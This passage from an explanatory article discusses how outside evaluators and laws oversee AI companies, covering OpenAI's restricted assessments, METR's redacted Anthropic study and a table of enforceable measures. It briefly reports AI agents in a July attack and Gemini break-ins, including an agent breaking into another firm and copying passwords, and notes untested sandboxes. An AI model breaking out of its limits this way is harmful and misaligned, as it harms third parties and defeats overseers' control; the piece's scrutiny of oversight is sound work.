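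OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme but say clearly that it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems fair. The assessors will see things no outsider has seen, and Apollo and Transluce can say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers can't keep the findings entirely to themselves.

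The most serious restriction for anyone interested in containment is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model this winter, it could tell the committee but not the public.

The assessments at OpenAI also focus on alignment and monitoring. None of the published descriptions mentions an outside test of the sandboxes and network limits, so outsiders probably won't check OpenAI's account of its new offline environment for some time.

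Deep access doesn't guarantee a report that other people can verify. METR interviewed staff and saw sensitive internal data for a separate study, published in November, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company's development was going about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. Readers must therefore trust METR instead of Anthropic, which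 is an improvement but doesn't let them check the redacted findings themselves.

Outside checks on the companies now depend heavily on METR, which studied the four companies, helped investigate the July attack, and has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. No other organisation currently has the same access to Anthropic, so none could correct METR if it misjudged something there.

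### What the law can compel

Every arrangement described so far depends on the company's consent. The next table shows what can be enforced. The entries for the EU, New York and Illinois are current as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documents, access to models for evaluation, fines |
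| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Filed in November 2026 | Records and testimony, if a court orders them |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents to the state |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Starts in 2028 | Audits by outsiders |

The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The Commission could clearly ask about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but it is less clear whether it could ask about the unreleased model that did most of the damage in July.

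California's case could reveal more about past events than any evaluator has. If the case gets far enough, the state can seek internal messages and question staff under oath about the losses of control it alleges. But lawsuits take years, a settlement could keep the records private, and the case concerns only one company.

The White House accord has had some effect, although nobody can enforce it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its outside assessments support its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. Companies under public pressure may keep such promises for a while. But under the accord they choose their own evaluators, and they could end the arrangement without breaking any law.

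The state laws should eventually make disclosure less a matter of company choice. Google kept its Gemini break-ins quiet because it saw no need to announce them, and a duty to report incidents would remove that option in cases the law covers. What companies must report will depend largely on the definition of an incident. If New York's authorities read it as requiring serious harm to people, a company may not have to report an agent that breaks into another firm and copies some passwords. Illinois's audits won't begin for at least another year, and by then the companies will probably have replaced every model discussed here.
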